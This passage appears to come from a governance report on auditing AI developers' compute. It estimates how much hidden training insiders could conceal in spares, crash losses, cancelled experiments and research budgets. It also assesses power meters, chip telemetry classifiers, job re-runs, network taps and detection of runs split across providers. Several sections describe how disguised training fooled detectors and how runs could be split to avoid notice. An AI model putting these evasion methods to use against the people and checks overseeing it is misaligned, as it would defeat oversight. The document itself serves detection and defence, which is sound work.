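Even a developer with nothing to hide would find discrepancies in its compute accounts, because machines break, researchers give up on ideas, and teams borrow one another's chips. An insider can use these ordinary events to hide a secret job, either by letting it pass as part of the unexplained discrepancy or by giving it a harmless label in the log. The accountants therefore need to know how much breakage, abandoned work and borrowing to expect.

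### Spare and broken chips

Large training jobs often have hot spares, working machines kept ready to replace any that fail. Dean and Larsen count hot spares and downtime as idle compute.

Published figures for spare machines vary widely. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes the training of an open 65-billion-parameter model, reports four spare nodes alongside 60 in use, or 6.3% of the total. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, provided only four spares for a job on 1,024 machines, because their failure data suggested that four would be enough about 99% of the time. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over two and a half years. The average node was available 99.5% of the time, but they projected that larger systems would need 5–20%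 extra machines to cover failures.

The K2 ratio would give the illustrative developer 31,250 spare chips, and the ByteDance ratio would give it about 1,950. Over 90 days, the difference is 63 million chip-hours, enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. An infrastructure manager could cite a published source for either ratio.

Spares and broken machines enlarge the remainder unless staff record them, but recording them lets an insider mark a busy machine as "spare" or "under repair". Long repairs are easier to check because they involve outside companies. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports 21 faults in three months on a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s. Restarting a node fixed ten, while three needed replacement parts from the vendor, which took days to weeks. If a block of machines has been under repair for a month, there should be a matching parts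 order.

Genuine faults also tend to recur on the same machines. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 73 days of operational logs from a 63-node training cluster and finds that the operators' exclusions were concentrated on certain nodes. It would be suspicious if hundreds of machines with no history of errors went out of service together, unless they shared a failed part such as a network switch.

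### Runs that crash and restart

In most large training runs, every chip has to work at the same time, so one failure stops the whole job. The job then restarts from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and repeats any work done since. Engineers track the lost time using effective training time, the share of elapsed time when the job makes progress.

Meta's interruption log in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) shows that the training run stopped 466 times over 54 days. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that at that scale something fails every 18 minutes and a full restart takes up to 10 minutes, leaving as little as 8 minutes for training. Their new method restarts only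 the group of chips with the fault while the other groups continue.

| Training job | GPUs | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | Over 90% |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | Up to 97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, recurring job | About 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, full restart | About 100,000 | 44% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, partial restart | About 100,000 | 80% |

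A stalled job usually keeps its chips, so the scheduler logs the lost hours as work and the remainder hardly changes. However, someone could exaggerate the losses. Suppose the illustrative developer uses 100,000 chips for 90 days, and the team reports 44% effective training time when the true figure is 80%. The false report would hide 78 million chip-hours, more than the 70 million needed for a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

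Engineers also stop runs on purpose. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts to change code or data across 778,135 jobs over three months. One job on 1,000 GPUs consisted of 28 separate runs in ten days. After changing the code, engineers sometimes go back several steps and rerun them to check that the results are still identical. An auditor who finds the same stretch of training logged twice therefore can't assume that one of the entries conceals another model.

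### Abandoned experiments

Most of the compute in some research clusters goes to jobs that never officially finish. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyses six months of jobs from 2023 on 4,704 GPUs at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. About 40% of the jobs failed, but they used 10% of the GPU time because most broke down early. Users cancelled about 7% of jobs, and these took more than 60% of the GPU time. Completed jobs used 20–30%.

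Konishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a medical language-model project that ran on their cluster until March 2025. Cancelled jobs took 73.5% of the GPU time and failed jobs 0.3%. The researchers often deliberately set a run's maximum length too high, then stopped the run once the model had stopped improving. A cancelled job may therefore have produced the model its owner wanted.

Other cancellations are real failures. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how large training jobs start up, mentions runs whose error suddenly rises and post-training ideas that don't quickly bring improvement.

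Abandoned experiments don't add to the unaccounted-for compute, because the scheduler has logged them. But a developer could convincingly disguise a secret run by labelling it "cancelled". That would explain why no model was released, and an auditor would expect to see the label on a large share of the compute.

### Chips that a job holds but barely uses

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored 319 GPUs at a university for several months and found that half of all jobs used less than 5% of the chips' processors on average. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), another academic study, calls chips "execution-idle" when a job occupies them but does little work. It cautions that academic clusters have a broader mix of short jobs, debugging and interactive sessions than many commercial ones.

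Large training jobs waste much less of their chips' time. In the SAKURAONE project, the median job on 17 to 32 nodes kept its chips busy 98.4% of the time, compared with 23.4% for jobs on a single node. (A busy chip can still be working far below its peak speed.)

Low utilisation doesn't affect accounts kept in chip-hours, but it creates a gap in accounts kept in FLOP. Wan and colleagues report that engineers made one training job 1.58 times as efficient while it was running. An auditor who assumed the final speed throughout could not explain 37% of the chip-hours from the job's early days.

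An insider might also run a second program on chips that an approved job barely uses, and the log would show only the approved job. This method leaves little room for a large training run. Jobs on four nodes or fewer took 4.6% of the GPU time in the SAKURAONE project, and their spare capacity would be scattered across many machines.

### Shared queues

Research teams often share a pool of chips. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of data and 4 million jobs from two Meta clusters with 24,000 GPUs between them. Each project had a quota, and a shared scheduler decided which job ran next. After two hours, a job could lose its chips to one with higher priority, and no job could run for more than seven days. The clusters averaged 83% and 85% utilisation. On the larger one, 60% of jobs completed, 24%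 failed and 10% lost their chips to other jobs.

Borrowing between teams doesn't change the company-wide remainder, because the scheduler still logs the hours, but it makes project totals harder to interpret. If the coding team in the illustrative ledger said it had borrowed its extra 28 million chip-hours from other teams, this might well be true, and there might be no record of who lent them.

A shared queue also breaks long jobs into fragments. At Meta, one job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, displacing other jobs 548 times. The scheduler should therefore give every fragment of a job the same job number. The developer should also attribute each chip-hour to the project that used it and record which project's quota it came from.

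### Open-ended research budgets

The largest part of research compute has the vaguest labels. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its 2024 spending from press reports of $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of costs spread over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it. Adding the training compute gave $5 billion for research and development, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models.

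The estimate is rough. The financial figures came from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so those for the fourth quarter were projections. For GPT-4.5, the largest training run, Epoch AI assumed 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days at $1.50–$3 per chip-hour. But even at the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the research and development total.

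Denain and Wu found a similar division at two Chinese companies. They caution that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the shares would differ if measured in FLOP. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's research and development compute would cost about $9 billion in 2025. If the division stayed the same, spending outside final runs grew from about $4.5 billion to $8 billion in a year.

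The illustrative developer logged 735 million chip-hours that didn't serve customers. If final training runs used 10% of them, about 660 million went to other research, which is six times the estimated idle time.

This large experimental share is a more serious problem than idle time. Measuring a chip's activity can disprove a false claim that it was idle. But chips used for research are supposed to be busy, so the auditor has to judge whether a "scaling experiment" really was one. Developers often train trial models before a final run, and a secret training run could look just like one of these and add nothing to the remainder.

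### How much training could fit in the slack

The table shows an estimate of how much hidden training the illustrative developer might overlook. The estimate assumes that 60% of the 660 million research chip-hours went to cancelled jobs, as in the Shanghai data.

| Cover for hidden training (illustrative) | Assumption | Chip-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time | A fifth of the 110 million is false | 22 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
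| Lost time in final training runs | Team reports 90% effective time; the truth is 97% | 5 million | 0.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Cancelled research jobs | A tenth of 400 million is false | 40 million | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Other research | A tenth of 260 million is false | 26 million | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | | 93 million | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

Even if the developer measured idle time perfectly, the compute in the other three rows could still hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The assumption that a tenth of the research could be misreported is a guess, because the published data show how jobs ended but not whether their owners described them honestly.

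### Reducing the slack

The developer can set slack budgets in advance, stating how many spares each cluster needs and how much time its training runs should lose. Kokolis and colleagues derive a formula for effective training time. If saving a checkpoint takes almost no time, it implies:

share of time lost ≈ nodes × failures per node per day × (restart time + half the time between checkpoints)

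Suppose the illustrative developer trains a model on 4,000 eight-chip nodes. Salpekar and colleagues observed 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, which would mean 9.2 a day on this run. If a restart takes five minutes and the job saves a checkpoint every ten, each interruption loses an average of ten minutes, five for the restart and five for work done since the last checkpoint. The run therefore loses 6.4% of its time. If the team reported losing 15%, the extra 8.6% would amount to 6 million chip-hours over a 90-day run, enough for about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

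This calculation takes researchers almost no time, but the allowance for failures has to follow the measured failure rate. On one of Meta's clusters, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days within a year. A fixed allowance would either raise false alarms when failures are frequent or leave too much room for undisclosed workloads when they are rare.

For experiments, the developer can require a short written statement of purpose, including the research question, the expected duration and any model the team intends to keep. Writing it might take two minutes. An insider can write something plausible, but then has to stick to it, and colleagues who know the subject can read it.

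Exploratory allocations can also have expiry dates, with renewals approved by someone else. At the illustrative developer, 5,000 chips for 30 days would provide 3.6 million chip-hours, enough for only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before renewal. Very short limits would disrupt honest work. In the SAKURAONE project, for example, 13.6% of jobs on 17 to 32 nodes ran for more than a week.

Reviewers should also examine a random sample of failed and cancelled runs, again weighting the selection by chip-hours. If 40 million of the 400 million cancelled chip-hours in the example were falsely reported, 30 random picks would have a 96% chance of including at least one false job. Finding a single disguised run of 10²⁵ FLOP with 95% probability would require about 170 picks. At two hours each, these would take 340 hours a quarter, which is less than one full-time reviewer's workload. Researchers would also lose some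 time answering questions.

A reviewer can use saved checkpoints to test a claim that a crash destroyed work. The reviewer can find the last checkpoint saved before the crash, confirm that the restarted job loaded it, and compare the number of training steps completed with the chip-hours used. A job that saves every hour should lose about half an hour of work in a typical crash. If the owner of a 32,000-chip job says that a crash destroyed three days of work, the claim covers 2.3 million chip-hours and needs an explanation. The reviewer should also check whether anyone has used the model since the run supposedly failed.

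Keeping every checkpoint would take a lot of storage. Konishi and colleagues describe a typical job on 256 GPUs that writes several terabytes every hour. At two terabytes each, 90 days of hourly checkpoints would fill 4.3 petabytes, more than twice the storage of their whole cluster. ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint at every step, but it keeps them in the memory and local disks of the training machines, where an auditor may not find them later. It would take less storage to record the step number and hash of every checkpoint outside the cluster and keep full copies of only a few. The auditor could then rerun a short stretch of training between two of these copies and check whether the results match.

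### Whether approval would slow research

Researchers may object that detailed approval would take more time than it is worth. Kokolis and colleagues argue that research clusters should maximise productivity and avoid unnecessary complexity. In the Shanghai data, the median job lasted two minutes, so a five-minute approval would take longer than the job. Wan and colleagues compare training a language model to a scientific experiment, in which engineers keep changing the code as they learn. If new projects took weeks to approve, researchers might also log work on new ideas under old projects, which would make the records less accurate.

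This is a good argument against approving every job, but review can be limited to jobs above a size threshold. In the SAKURAONE project, jobs on 17 or more nodes were only 3.3% of jobs but used 73.3% of the GPU time. In one of the two Shanghai clusters, jobs on at least 256 GPUs used more than 96% of the GPU time.

Suppose the illustrative developer reviews research jobs that use more than 100,000 chip-hours. Its 735 million chip-hours a quarter allow at most 7,350 such jobs, or about 80 a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take fewer than four full-time staff. Someone could split a run of 10²⁵ FLOP into about 70 jobs just below the threshold, so the threshold should also apply to each person's total chip-hours within a project.

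The review needn't delay the work either. If the project already has approval, a large job can start immediately and a reviewer can look at it within a day. By then, a secret job on 50,000 chips would have used 1.2 million chip-hours, less than 2% of what a 10²⁶ FLOP run requires.

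## Checking the records against independent measurements

An insider with administrator rights might edit the job log before anyone reviews it, so the accountants need evidence from systems the insider doesn't control. Electricity use is the simplest kind. At the illustrative developer, the accountants found 1,250 nodes at the leased sites that had never run a scheduled job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a chip as drawing a constant 250 watts, plus up to 850 watts more when it is working. At those rates, the 10,000 chips in the nodes would draw 2.5 megawatts if idle and up to 11 megawatts if in use. The partner that runs the site could see the difference on its own meter, which nobody at the developer can edit.

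### Estimating compute with sensors outside the chips

A power meter can show that a chip is busy, but not how many calculations it is doing. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the code. They set out three ways to compare total compute with declared compute using sensors outside the chips.

| Option | Total compute | Compute that declared jobs explain | Assumption about utilisation |
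|---|---|---|---|
| A | Count active chip-hours | Declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation) | Declared jobs ran efficiently |
| B | Estimate FLOP from power draw and similar measurements | Declared FLOP × allowance for repeated calculations | None about speed, but repeated calculations stay within a fixed allowance |
| C | Count active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose physical pattern matches a verified job | None directly, but nobody can produce the same pattern in fewer chip-hours |

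In option A, the verifier assumes a high utilisation so that a developer can't gain hidden compute by running its code faster than expected. Suppose the illustrative developer declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that took 70 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. A verifier who assumes 50%, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in training, would count only 56 million of those chip-hours as explained, and the developer would appear to be hiding the other 14 million. If the verifier instead assumed 40% and the developer had reached 50%, the run would have taken only 56 million chip-hours, and the developer could use the remaining 14 million for a secret run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

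Option B avoids guessing the speed but needs a reliable conversion from energy to calculations, which depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and cooling. Baker and colleagues expect that the same readings may fit different numbers of operations, for example depending on whether the chip was training or doing inference. The verifier also has to decide how many repeated calculations to allow. With no allowance, the developer in the earlier example that declared 10²⁵ FLOP and performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ would have a third of its work unexplained. Inference doesn't normally repeat calculations, so the option suits it better. Kimpson and colleagues, who include Baker, are less hopeful about this use of energy, writing that total energy limits the amount of computation only weakly when the operator is trying to mislead the verifier.

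For option C, the verifier works out the pattern each declared job should produce, either by running the job on similar trusted hardware or by modelling it, and compares that with the measured pattern. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat might be able to reproduce a job's pattern in less time, and they want researchers to test whether this is possible.

As of July 2025, the sensors and the models of each job's power use were still open problems. Counting active chip-hours is much easier. An ordinary electricity meter on the unit that supplies each server would be enough, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Someone also has to check for unmetered cables and backup generators. A single meter for the whole data centre is cheaper but less accurate, because the verifier has to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment.

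For an internal audit, this simple count may be the most valuable measurement. With server meters, the developer in the example could measure most of its idle time instead of relying on an estimate that might be off by 22 million chip-hours.

### Recognising training by its power draw

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect the rhythm of a training run at a site whose operator had declared only inference.

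The study had no measurements from a real site, so it used a simulated one. One large job, either training or inference, took 90% of the load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The rhythm of a real run drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest. To follow this drift, the study used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a tone as its pitch changes.

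When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% once the rhythm drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Meters that record only total energy would therefore show that chips were busy but not that they were training.

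Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight strategies for hiding the run. Only one worked well, and its strongest form hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, however, the method caught at least 87% of the runs that used this strategy, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. It caught 44% within the first hour. Recording for longer than a day would have caught almost none of the runs it missed.

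In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter language model, the successful hiding strategy also needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. If the same penalty applied to a frontier model, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the illustrative developer would need between 135 and 258 million chip-hours instead of 70 million. That is 13–24% of the quarter's capacity, so hiding the run from the meter would make it much easier to find in the accounts. It is unknown whether the penalty applies at that scale.

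The simulation is a weak basis for predicting results at a real site. Its model of training uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with real power data. Some legitimate workloads, including certain kinds of bulk inference, also have a regular rhythm and could set off the alarm. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power draw for the benefit of the grid could remove the signal, in which case the meter would have to go between that equipment and the chips.

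Detection also depends on the hidden job's share of the load. Even when the main training run took only 20% of the load, the smallest share tested, the method caught every run. But an insider's 10²⁵ FLOP run on 3,250 chips would be only 2.5% of the load at cloud B, where the illustrative developer rents 130,000 chips. That is closer to the small training jobs in the simulation, which took 1.25% each and which the method treats as normal background. The developer would need meters on individual rows or racks to notice such a run.

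### Readings from the chips themselves

Nvidia's chips already report measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use, and software can collect these without slowing the job. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of these measurements, sampled once a second, to build a classifier that recognises training. They collected data from 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine types of chip. The runs covered training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing, and 421 were disguised training runs.

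The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised jobs run on types of chip that were not in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari then went through five rounds of inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. It learned to catch every disguise it was trained on, but its accuracy was between 43% and 87% against unfamiliar disguises that exploited knowledge of its inner workings. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once, even when that type of disguise was not in its training data.

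This experiment used real hardware, which is a major advantage over the power simulation, but it was small. All the runs together took about 117 chip-hours, on machines with at most eight chips. The classifier also mistook other work for training 3.1% of the time. At that rate, the 205 million chip-hours the illustrative developer spends serving customers would produce about 6 million chip-hours of false alarms a quarter, nearly as much as a real 10²⁵ FLOP run would take. Rahman and Tajdari point out that users can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but they would then miss more training.

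The bigger problem for an insider check is that the results hold only if nobody can falsify the readings. Someone who controls the machine's software could make it report any value. In some of their tests, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with an external plug meter. A developer can do the same for a whole rack by comparing the total power its chips report with the rack's own meter. An insider who falsified the chips' readings would have to explain why the rack was using more electricity than its chips reported.

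### Logging built into the chips

A more secure approach is to have the chip produce records that even an administrator can't forge. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the most detailed view of what chips are doing. Some of the necessary features are already common, such as secure boot, which lets a machine start only with approved software, and confidential computing, which protects data and code while a program is running. However, no one has solved all the technical problems of turning these features into a trustworthy log of AI workloads, and owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

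*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. The second processor could sign statements such as "this model was trained with less than a certain number of FLOP" without revealing the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the signing key. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to check only simpler rules.

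*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. It also judged that the vast majority of the methods it reviewed needed years of research. At the start of December 2026, a forum post by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still said the technical tools for verifying a treaty were not ready to deploy (*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*).

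### Re-running samples of declared jobs

Meters and chip readings are of little use when someone logs a job's type correctly but lies about its contents. An auditor can test such a record by rerunning part of the job. If the log includes the code, the data, the starting model and the finished model, the auditor should be able to reproduce the finished model from the starting one. The rerun time also shows whether the job needed all the chip-hours logged for it.

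Suppose saved copies of the model divide the illustrative developer's declared 10²⁶ FLOP run into 1,000 equal stretches of 70,000 chip-hours. If a tenth of the stretches were false, re-running 29 random ones would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would take 2 million chip-hours, or about 85 days on a separate audit cluster of 1,000 chips. If only 1% were false, the auditor would need to re-run about 300 stretches for the same chance. That would take 21 million chip-hours, which is 2% of the company's capacity and 30 times the 0.7 million chip-hours that were false. Shorter stretches take less compute to re-run but require more saved copies.

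Rounding used to make it seriously difficult to check records by re-running logged requests. Two chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers, so an honest re-run may not match exactly, and a cheat could blame a mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that, for inference, software can simulate the chip's rounding and reproduce the original result exactly. An auditor could therefore run randomly chosen requests through the declared model and treat any mismatch as a real discrepancy, which would expose a developer that had secretly swapped in another model.

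Training is harder to check than inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, cautions against concentrating on inference, partly because methods that verify only inference would suit a complete pause on training but not an agreement that allowed some training to continue. A developer's internal audit also needs to verify training, since most of the developer's compute goes to training and research that it wants to allow. Baker and colleagues also list recognising code or data designed to pass a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

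Re-running jobs is much more practical for catching an insider than for enforcing a treaty. Rival states need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". A company's auditor can use a small cluster that the company already owns, provided that the people who run it don't report to the suspect.

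### Recording network traffic

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues describe taps between chips, which would let a verifier check whether the traffic matches the declared job. When they wrote, nobody had worked out how to do that analysis, and the strongest versions of this approach would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) instead puts the taps at the edge of the cluster, on every cable that carries data in or out. Each tap computes hashes of the traffic. An auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. The operator can't substitute something harmless, because its hash would be different. This is meant to stop anyone from secretly getting the results of an undeclared job out of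 the cluster.

This check could work well against an insider who wants to take a secret model elsewhere. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 400-gigabyte file, and the hashes would let an auditor prove later which file had left. The check would work less well if the insider left the model in place and sent it questions, since that traffic might look like any other user's.

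MIRI's system design combines network taps with repeated re-running, resource accounting and physical monitoring, so that each method can expose errors in the others. A forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, argues that the system needs testing to find its typical false positives, and that both sides should agree on a procedure for investigating an alarm until they can attribute it to a technical error or to malice. A company should have such a procedure too, because otherwise a powerful suspect could dismiss every discrepancy as a faulty sensor.

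Limiting the network may be more useful than monitoring it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it especially promising to connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry the text that customers send and receive, but not the much larger exchanges that a big training run needs. If the illustrative developer built its customer-service clusters this way, an insider would find them nearly useless for training a large model, regardless of what the log recorded.

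### The 6% error estimate in VCAD

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic version of VCAD is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. Of the seven possible attacks they analyze, five target the logging, one uses external compute, and one misclassifies capabilities work. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under this pressure.

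In their one-sentence summary of that argument, Dean and Larsen don't specify what the 6% measures. It could be the share of a company's compute that might be missing from the accounts, or the error in the published split between capabilities work and everything else. Lifland treats these as two separate things for an auditor to verify.

If the 6% is a limit on hidden compute, a developer could still hide a very large job. At the illustrative developer, 6% of capacity over 90 days is 65 million chip-hours, enough for a training run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. Over two weeks, 6% would be 10 million chip-hours, or 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and these amounts would accumulate across successive periods.

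If the 6% is instead the error in the capabilities split, it is almost no help in detecting a secret run by insiders, who can accurately label the run as capabilities R&D. An error of 6% may be acceptable for verifying a slowdown, since a company that claimed to spend 20% of its compute on capabilities and really spent 26% would still have slowed down a great deal. But a secret model trained with that 6% of compute could be close to the company's best.

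### Which measurements help to catch an insider

Training differs physically from inference. Rahman and Tajdari note that training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, and large training runs also have their regular rhythm. Approved and unapproved runs have no such physical difference, so every sensor would give the same readings for the two runs compared earlier, one for the next public model and one for the chief executive's "special projects".

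Measurements can still prevent some of the lies that an insider might tell to keep a job away from the approval check.

| False record | Evidence that could contradict it | Readiness for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Busy chips marked as idle or under repair | Power meters on servers or racks | Ready |
| Training logged as customer inference | Chip readings, fast power meters | Promising in small tests and simulations |
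| Wrong model logged for an inference job | Re-running logged requests | Demonstrated in research |
| Too many chip-hours logged for a training job | Re-running a sample | Practical for simple cases, but vulnerable to specially designed code and data |
| Accurate log entry for a job with no genuine approval | None of these measurements | Needs the project register and a review of the code |

A developer that wants to catch insiders should start with power meters. It can fit them at the sites it owns or leases, which hold 18,750 eight-chip servers in the case of the illustrative developer. For the chips it rents in the cloud, it has to ask the provider for equivalent data. Collecting the chips' own readings is also worthwhile, because the software already exists, but the readings should go straight to storage that the infrastructure team can't edit. The developer has an advantage over a treaty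 inspector in interpreting the readings, because it can label as many examples of its own jobs as it likes. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, classification by power use is likely to be difficult against a state, but more feasible if the verifier temporarily has access to the code and can label examples correctly.

A small audit cluster for re-running jobs should come next, because re-running is the only one of these methods that requires someone to look at what a job did. The auditor may find that a run labelled as a test of a new data filter produced a finished model that nobody on the project had asked for.

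Sealed enclosures and taps between chips are poor value for this purpose until they are much further developed. Their main advantage is letting rivals verify each other's work without revealing secrets, which matters much less inside one company. They would be more useful if the suspect were the chief executive, who could order staff to falsify ordinary readings. Even then, it would be cheaper to send the meter data directly to an auditor the chief executive can't dismiss.

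## Finding a job split among providers or sites

A cloud provider's records cover only its own machines, so someone who splits a training run among several providers can make each part look ordinary. Suppose a customer rents 6,500 H100s from each of five cloud companies for 90 days. Each company supplies 14 million chip-hours, enough for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Each might assume the customer is a mid-sized AI firm, but the five parts total 10²⁶ FLOP.

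Researchers call splitting a job among providers or sites compute structuring, after the practice of breaking a large bank transaction into small ones that the bank doesn't have to report. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, a provider can fairly easily spot a run split among its own data centres, because it has all the records, but it's harder for the provider to spot a run that other companies partly host.

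A developer avoids this problem if its books cover every provider it uses. The five parts still add up to 70 million chip-hours, or 6.5% of the illustrative developer's capacity, wherever they ran. Adding the sites together can also reveal a job that is spread too thinly to detect reliably at any one site. Suppose a hidden run takes 2.5% of capacity at each of this developer's six sites, or 27 million chip-hours in total. If each site's account has a standard error of 1% and the alarm is set at three standard errors, the chance of detecting the run at a single site is 31%. Independent errors partly cancel in the company-wide account, which lowers the standard error to about 0.5% and raises the chance of detection to 96%. Combining the accounts loses this advantage if all six sites share the same error.

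### A method for detecting compute structuring

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for providers and regulators to find split runs. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers know who their customers are, can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and data transfers, and will share key facts about large jobs with one another or a regulator. They also assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. They would count detection as a success if it forced the work to take three years or more, because the field would have moved on by then.

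The figure of ten providers may already be too low. Anthropic alone has compute deals with at least eight companies. Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important, but every extra provider is another company that has to agree to share records.

Their method has six steps:

1. Ask the customer what each job is. If the customer declares it as training, accept that.
2. Otherwise, compare the job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its nodes with three thresholds. A job that reaches all three counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as potential training.
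3. For each period of time, gather all of the customer's suspected training jobs.
4. Add up jobs that ran one after another. If their total operations or their combined rate is above the limit, flag the customer for inspection.
5. Do the same for jobs that ran side by side and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
6. Repeat the test for mixtures of the two.

One proposal for a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations is to set a threshold of 10²⁴ for single jobs, which would still detect the pieces of a run at the limit if it were split into 100 equal parts.

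Seferis and Fist consider three ways to evade a limit, but they assess the method against each by argument, without experiments. In the first, a customer trains in stages, passing a partly trained model from one provider to the next. This doesn't help the customer, because the rate of computation stays the same. In the second, a customer disguises training as something else, such as serving users or forecasting the weather. They argue that a disguise can only add activity, since the training still needs the same number of operations. In the third, several providers train copies of the model side by side. The copies have to exchange updates, and Seferis and Fist expect this traffic to remain large and regular enough to notice even after a 500-fold reduction.

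Rahman and Tajdari point out that this defence fails if customers can hide training from the providers hosting it. The method reduces that risk by treating a job as suspicious when it reaches any one threshold, but this causes many false alarms. To keep anyone from completing 10²⁶ operations in under three years, the rate threshold would have to be about 10¹⁸ operations per second. Roughly 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation reach that rate, so many honest companies would exceed it. As written, the method also checks every combination of jobs. Forty jobs form about a trillion combinations, so a working version would need shortcuts.

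The illustrative developer has 500,000 chips, so it would be permanently flagged for inspection whether or not an insider was misusing them. The data-exchange test in step 5 is much more useful for an internal audit. If two jobs from supposedly unrelated projects keep exchanging large amounts of data, they may be parts of one training run, and the accountants can ask both project leaders why the jobs are exchanging data.

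Seferis and Fist name several trends that could weaken their method. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year, so regulators would have to keep lowering the thresholds. Someone might also train the parts of a "mixture of experts" model (one made up of specialised sub-models) separately and combine them only at the end. Almost no data would then pass between the parts, so step 5 would fail, and detection would be even harder if each part could be small. Regulators might then need chips that can prove what they ran. Models that anyone can download pose a different problem, because removing their safety training takes very little compute.

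### How training works over slow links

In ordinary large-scale training, copies of the model exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast links. A method called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy for many steps before combining its changes with those from other sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can wait up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cuts the bandwidth they need by a factor of 500. Compressing the updates cuts bandwidth further.

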